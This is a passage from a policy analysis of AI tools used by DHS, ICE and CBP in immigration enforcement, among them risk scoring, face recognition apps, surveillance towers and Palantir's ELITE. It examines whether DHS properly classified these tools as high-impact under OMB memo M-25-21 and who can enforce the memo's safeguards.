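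ICE also points to its results. Lyons (2026), the head of ICE, told Congress that the agency had arrested nearly 457,000 people between Trump's inauguration and 30 March 2026, including more than 281,000 with criminal histories. But these totals don't distinguish arrests that began with an AI-generated lead, so they cannot show whether ELITE or any other tool made enforcement more accurate.

### Scoring people

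ICE built the Hurricane Score in-house to estimate how likely people in its Alternatives to Detention program were to abscond. The program supervises people outside detention through check-ins and monitoring technology. During a periodic case review, an officer or analyst entered details such as the person's number of violations, time in the program and whether they had a travel document. The model compared these details with patterns in closed cases and produced a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk. The officer could then tighten or relax the person's supervision.

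According to DHS's *Hurricane Score* entry, the model was a "quasi-binomial" classifier, a statistical tool that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. DHS said the score helped officers review thousands of cases consistently and could reveal patterns they might miss. It also acknowledged that a falsely high score could lead to stricter conditions if officers relied on it too much, and it told officers to treat the score as one factor among many.

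DHS reviewed the score in 2024, more than five years after ICE began using it, and found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. Hysen's team then compared scores with what people had done, and found no meaningful differences in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* welcomed the test but said the test did not address other risks ICE had listed, such as unrepresentative training data.

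ICE had retired the score by July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, guessed that it had not helped the agency as intended. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. ICE has also used the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people after an arrest. DHS did not consider this tool AI in 2024, so the inventory does not show whether ICE still uses it.

### Watching places and vehicles

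CBP's surveillance towers along the border predate Trump's second term. Their sensors detect movement, and AI classifies each object as a human or something with a similar shape. An agent reviews each alert and decides whether to respond. Hysen said the towers' AI would have been more consequential if it predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group or sent agents out without human review. Just Security countered that the alerts are meant to start a process that ends in detention, even though a person makes the decision.

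License plate readers photograph passing cars, and software reads each plate and records the time and place. An officer who searches for a plate can reconstruct the car's movements or get an alert when it passes another camera. *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), a brief from STPP, a University of Michigan policy program, reports that ICE recently contracted with Flock Safety for real-time plate data. Flock has sold nearly 80,000 cameras to police departments, schools, hospitals, malls and other customers, so its data can cover places where ICE has no equipment of its own. ICE's inventory entry for license plate analysis has changed from deployed back to pilot, and DHS gave no reason.

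Border Patrol has also used financial data to choose which drivers to stop. *Border patrol stories* (Cushing, 2026) quotes a 404 Media investigation of the agency's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. In one case, an agent gave local police information about a man driving across Montana. The police stopped him on the pretext of an obstructed license plate and charged him with drunk driving. The agent wrote that law enforcement databases had suggested "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Border Patrol and CBP defended the practice.

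The passages quoted from the agent's document support the conclusion that an agent reviewed databases containing financial information. Cushing goes further and infers that an algorithm searches bank records in bulk, but the passages do not establish whether AI flagged the driver.

### Face recognition for local police

ICE is extending face recognition to local police through 287(g) agreements, under which state and local officers carry out immigration enforcement. Lyons told Congress that the number of agreements had risen by 1,075% since Trump took office. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had released Mobile Identify, an app for these officers that was available only until December. A DHS privacy document that became public in June 2026 describes another app, the ICE Task Force Module, that could reach more than a thousand agencies. Some local police already have it, according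 to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

The new app compares a face with more than 250 million DHS and State Department records. It shows the officer either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). Local officers seem to get less personal data from it than federal agents get from Mobile Fortify, which could limit misuse but could also make a false match harder to spot. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the app would push police into immigration decisions they have no training to make.

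In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. A detective had allegedly relied on face recognition alone to identify a check fraud suspect, and the man spent time in jail before he showed that he had not been at the bank. The ruling lets the man's lawsuit continue and does not decide whether the allegations are true. It concerns a city police department and does not bind courts elsewhere, but lawyers could make the same argument about an arrest based only on a Mobile Fortify match.

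A bill from Representative Bennie Thompson and other Democrats would go further by confining Mobile Fortify and Mobile Identify to ports of entry and stopping DHS from sharing them with other police forces. DHS would also have to destroy any new image or fingerprint of a US citizen within 12 hours, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*. Because the bill targets these apps, it might not cover the Task Force Module without an amendment or a broad reading.

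### Connecting the data

ICE is also connecting the systems that supply these tools. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reports that by October 2026 ICE was building a common layer for data and AI across its enforcement systems and had deployed 12 AI applications. MuleSoft, software that lets separate programs exchange data, links ERO with other agencies and with Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigation branch. ICE's chief data officer, Cairn Quiroga, said the agency needs data from all of DHS's components to do its job (GovCIO Media, *ICE Targets Interoperable Data Platform Within Five Years*).

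An investigator can move quickly from a phone number to an address, then to a car and its pattern of travel. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* traces these steps through ICE's existing tools, but cautions that the leaked list does not prove that ICE combines every source automatically. DHS also plans a single search system for faces, fingerprints and iris scans. WIRED reported in February 2026 that the department would probably have to convert old records or build software to translate between incompatible formats.

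Sharing records between agencies can also spread mistakes. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records from Maine show how information about people in ICE's files can feed CBP's border screening. If ICE wrongly records someone as the subject of an investigation, a CBP officer could act on that record the next time the person enters the country.

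## How DHS applied the high-impact rules

In the January 2026 inventory, DHS classed 51 of its 205 active AI uses as high-impact, which made M-25-21's minimum practices mandatory for them. It classed 108 as not high-impact. The other 46 fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but DHS determined that they did not meet the definition and so did not need the minimum practices. Many of the 46 belonged to ICE and CBP, according to FedScoop.

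Varoon Mathur, a former adviser on AI at OMB, told FedScoop that the classifications were "jarring to see". If the 51 high-impact uses also came from OMB's presumed categories, as most of them probably did, DHS exempted almost half of the uses that the presumption covered. Exempting that many could be justified, because OMB's list is broad and much of DHS's work is law enforcement or immigration, but whether it was depends heavily on the reasons DHS gave.

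DHS classes some tools as "not high-impact" without first rebutting a presumption that they are high-impact. One example is ICE's tool for sorting tips, described in the entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. OMB's list doesn't include such work, so DHS could take the view that no presumption applied.

### The argument that a human decides

For most of the 46 uses, DHS argued that the tool supports a decision without being a principal basis for it. The full argument has four steps:

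1. An AI use is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety.
2. The tool gives information to an officer, who reviews it and decides what to do.
3. When an officer reviews the output and makes the decision, the output is not a principal basis for it.
4. The tool is therefore not high-impact.

DHS uses OMB's own definition of high-impact AI and can usually show that an officer makes the final decision. Its argument is weaker where it assumes that an officer's review stops the AI's output from being a principal basis for that decision. OMB rejects this as a general rule, since under M-25-21 AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But OMB also accepts in a footnote that AI can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it, so an agency has to ask how much the officer relied on the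 output. Because OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", a decision can have more than one, and it isn't enough to show that the officer also considered other things.

DHS has not applied its argument consistently. CBP uses a tool that searches social media for threats and for reasons to refuse someone entry. DHS says in its *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* entry that an analyst manually reviews the results and that they are not the sole basis for any action, but it still classed the tool as high-impact. In 2024, Hysen classed the Hurricane Score as rights-impacting because it was "one (of many) factors" in officers' decisions. M-24-10's broader presumption may explain that decision, but DHS classed the social media tool as high-impact under the current memo.

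Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, raises a more fundamental objection in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), arguing that people cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it. By the time an officer sees the output, the system has selected its sources, left things out and framed the answer. The officer often cannot check those choices and cannot forget the result.

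Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, reports that ICE plans to have nearly 30 contractors monitor social media around the clock and has bought access to a platform that can analyze more than 8 billion posts a day. The contractors could review only a tiny fraction of those posts, so software would have to select almost everything they saw.

Froude shows that AI influences decisions, but M-25-21 requires more than influence for a use to count as high-impact. If any influence were enough, OMB's footnote would have no purpose. Froude's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of the memo than as proof that DHS misread it. Whether DHS misclassified a tool depends on how officers use it.

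### ELITE

DHS does not class ELITE, the Palantir app that helps ICE find people to arrest, as high-impact. Its reasons are that the AI's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers validate them before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

There is a reasonable case for this. An address is not grounds for arrest, and copying one from an old warrant is clerical work. OMB's memo also covers only the functions of a system that use or rely on AI. DHS can therefore assess the address extraction separately from ELITE's maps and dossiers, even though officers see them all in the same app.

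But an address determines which home officers visit, and a wrong one can send ICE to someone it was not looking for. DHS itself calls ELITE's outputs "enriched leads" and says they are actionable. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that ICE uses the app to identify targets and direct enforcement, and raises legal doubts about its reliance on confidence scores. DHS does not mention those scores in its justification. If the scores rate addresses that the language model extracted, they arguably rely on AI too, and DHS should have considered them.

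DHS's classification is fair if officers confirm the address from a separate, recent record before a visit. If they go mainly because ELITE supplied the address, its output looks like a principal basis for the visit. DHS says officers validate "the source of AI outputs". That check would catch a copying error but not an address that was already out of date in the source.

### The surveillance towers

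DHS also exempted CBP's surveillance towers, reasoning that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". The Marshall Project (2026) explains that DHS distinguishes technology that detects movement from technology that uses biometrics to identify or track individuals.

Froude objects that border officials cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts "dictate where armed government forces are dispatched". On this view, the AI's classification of an object as a person is a principal basis for sending agents. A resulting arrest has legal effects, and even an encounter with agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

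This fits OMB's definition better than Froude's general point about influence does, because it identifies a specific decision that depends on the output. DHS's best reply is that an agent looks at the image before anyone goes out. The agent can usually see whether the object is a person or an animal, so the review should catch false alarms. An officer cannot tell by looking at an address in ELITE whether the person still lives there. DHS's position is therefore easier to defend for the towers than for ELITE, although the agent reviews only what the software flagged.

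An agency can also apply the safeguards without settling the classification. Hysen reached the same conclusion about the towers in 2024, but still ordered CBP to apply M-24-10's minimum practices to them by 1 February 2025 because of public interest. It is unclear whether CBP did so. DHS plans to increase the number of towers from 830 to 2,300 by 2034, according to the digital rights group EFF, which cites a government audit. If it does, the question will affect more people.

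### Mobile Fortify before the deadline

DHS classed several of its AI tools for immigration enforcement as high-impact, so Froude's general claim that it declined to do so is wrong. DHS gave that label to the face-matching app Mobile Fortify, in both ICE's entry and CBP's, and to ICE's license plate tool and the Hurricane Score. Nextgov counted 35 high-impact uses in law enforcement. The concern with these tools was whether DHS had put the safeguards in place.

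In January 2026, DHS had not finished putting the required safeguards in place for Mobile Fortify, although officers had been using the app for eight months. In the AI inventory entry for ICE's use of the app, DHS marked every safeguard as in progress, including the testing that OMB requires before deployment. ICE had not finished the impact assessment, so it had not identified the app's potential effects. It was still developing monitoring, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal.

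The deadline of 3 April 2026 was still two months away. But OMB also requires an impact assessment "before deploying" high-impact AI, and ICE introduced the app nearly seven weeks after OMB issued the memo. DHS could argue that the 365-day deadline applied to new tools as well as old ones, but an assessment done after deployment cannot inform the decision to deploy.

DHS had also not separately assessed the app's effects on privacy. An initial review found that Mobile Fortify required a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing documents were sufficient, according to a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025).

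### The July 2026 revision

DHS next publicly described its safeguards in July, when it posted a revised inventory dated 12 June. FedScoop found that the department had generally filled in the missing information for high-impact uses. For Mobile Fortify, DHS now says it has established "sufficient monitoring protocols". It gives no monitoring results or error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

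It is unclear whether DHS met the April deadline. OMB told agencies to document their safeguards by then and be ready to report them, but did not require them to publish the details that day, so DHS may have finished on time and posted the results later. If it did not finish on time, it should have stopped using Mobile Fortify until it had. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that there should be "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July. DHS did not respond to FedScoop.

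The department also changed the status of several tools:

| Tool | Change since January | DHS's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | No longer high-impact; safeguard information deleted | None given |
| Consular Consolidated Database (visa records) | No longer high-impact | It works as an advanced search function |
| Answer Engine (airport security agency, TSA) | Now high-impact | None given |
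| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Moved from deployed to pilot; safeguard information deleted | None given |
| AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool (ICE) | Retired | None reported |

Bowman considered the change to CBP's traveler tool possibly the most troubling, because the agency had done the safeguard work and then removed the evidence of it. DHS at least explained its decision on the visa database, but the explanation is questionable. Officers screen visa applications with the database, which uses face recognition to detect fraud, so a match could weigh heavily in a visa decision.

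The change to the license plate tool may have brought it under the memo's exemption for pilots. ICE had been using the tool since September 2025. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether ICE reduced its use of the tool or only relabeled it. The deleted fields had contained only the words "in progress".

ICE's résumé screener used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants. ICE started using the screener in January 2026, before finishing the tests and impact assessment, and retired it within about six months. The duty to shut down non-compliant tools may have led ICE to retire it, but ICE's hiring was also under public scrutiny at the time, which could explain the decision equally well.

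Critics acknowledged some improvements. Bowman said DHS deserved credit for revisiting the inventory during the year, and that the new label for Answer Engine made the inventory more honest. Bowman also praised the entry for ICE's translation tool, which names the vendor, the risks and the measures against them, but objected that the inventory had been late to disclose ICE's use of the tool in immigration interviews. Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from DHS's decision to publish an update before the next annual inventory was due.

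Outside reviewers disagree about how well DHS meets its disclosure duties. EconoTimes reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. That finding does not establish that the tools are accurate or that the safeguards work. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's "minimal transparency standards".

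### Earlier downgrades and missing tools

DHS was already exempting tools under Biden. In December 2024, Hysen determined that 27 uses in the categories OMB presumed to affect rights or safety did not affect them enough to need safeguards, while 39 did. DHS thus exempted about 41% of these uses, compared with 47% in January 2026. The comparison is rough because the rules and DHS's way of counting differed, but it does not suggest a sharp break between the two administrations.

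Some of the exemptions were easy to justify. One tool told work permit applicants whether their photo was clear enough to print on a card, and did not affect whether they got the permit. Hysen also described a fuller review than DHS has for the 2026 decisions. The department's privacy and civil rights offices examined each agency's initial classification before he made the final decision.

Compliance was incomplete then too. Hysen reported that 24 of the 29 deployed uses that affected rights or safety met the required practices. OMB gave DHS until December 2025 to bring the other five into compliance, including two CBP tools for searching social media. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) found that DHS had left blank the questions about adverse impacts, differences between demographic groups and appeals for 90% of its 198 listed uses. DHS therefore answered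 them for only about 20 uses, fewer than the 39 it had identified as affecting rights or safety.

The public inventory also omitted tools. According to Mackler, records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the inventory listed 23. Differences in counting may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. EconoTimes reports that DHS had no formal justification for leaving out the 66 uses that the Inspector General found only in the department's internal records.

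DHS has also counted something as AI that was not. In an earlier audit, GAO checked two cybersecurity entries in the inventory and found this error in one of them. DHS had no procedure for verifying that its entries were correctly labeled.

### Who can enforce the memo

M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so someone Mobile Fortify misidentifies cannot sue DHS for violating the memo. Within DHS, the Chief AI Officer is responsible for enforcing the safeguards and can also waive them. OMB can demand the department's records and review its compliance, but the memo sets no penalty for agencies that keep using noncompliant tools.

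The Inspector General and GAO can investigate and publish their findings, but cannot order DHS to switch off a tool. The Inspector General warned in the 2025 audit that weak governance increased the risk of AI infringing on people's safety and rights, according to Biometric Update. Congress has more power, since it could write the safeguards into law or refuse to fund a tool that lacks them.

People can still sue under other laws. A wrongly arrested person could rely on the Constitution, as the plaintiff in the Kentucky face recognition case did. Mackler points to the E-Government Act of 2002, which requires agencies to assess the privacy effects of new systems that handle personal data. Mackler argues that the government would need no new legislation to suspend every system that lacks a completed and published assessment.

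Other groups are using public records law to find out which safeguards exist. The Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, has requested records on how often officers use Mobile Fortify, which databases it searches and what rules govern it. Just Futures Law, one of the groups that obtained the 2024 records, is suing for information about ELITE and ImmigrationOS. Public records lawsuits can force DHS to release documents, but not to test a tool or let people appeal its results.
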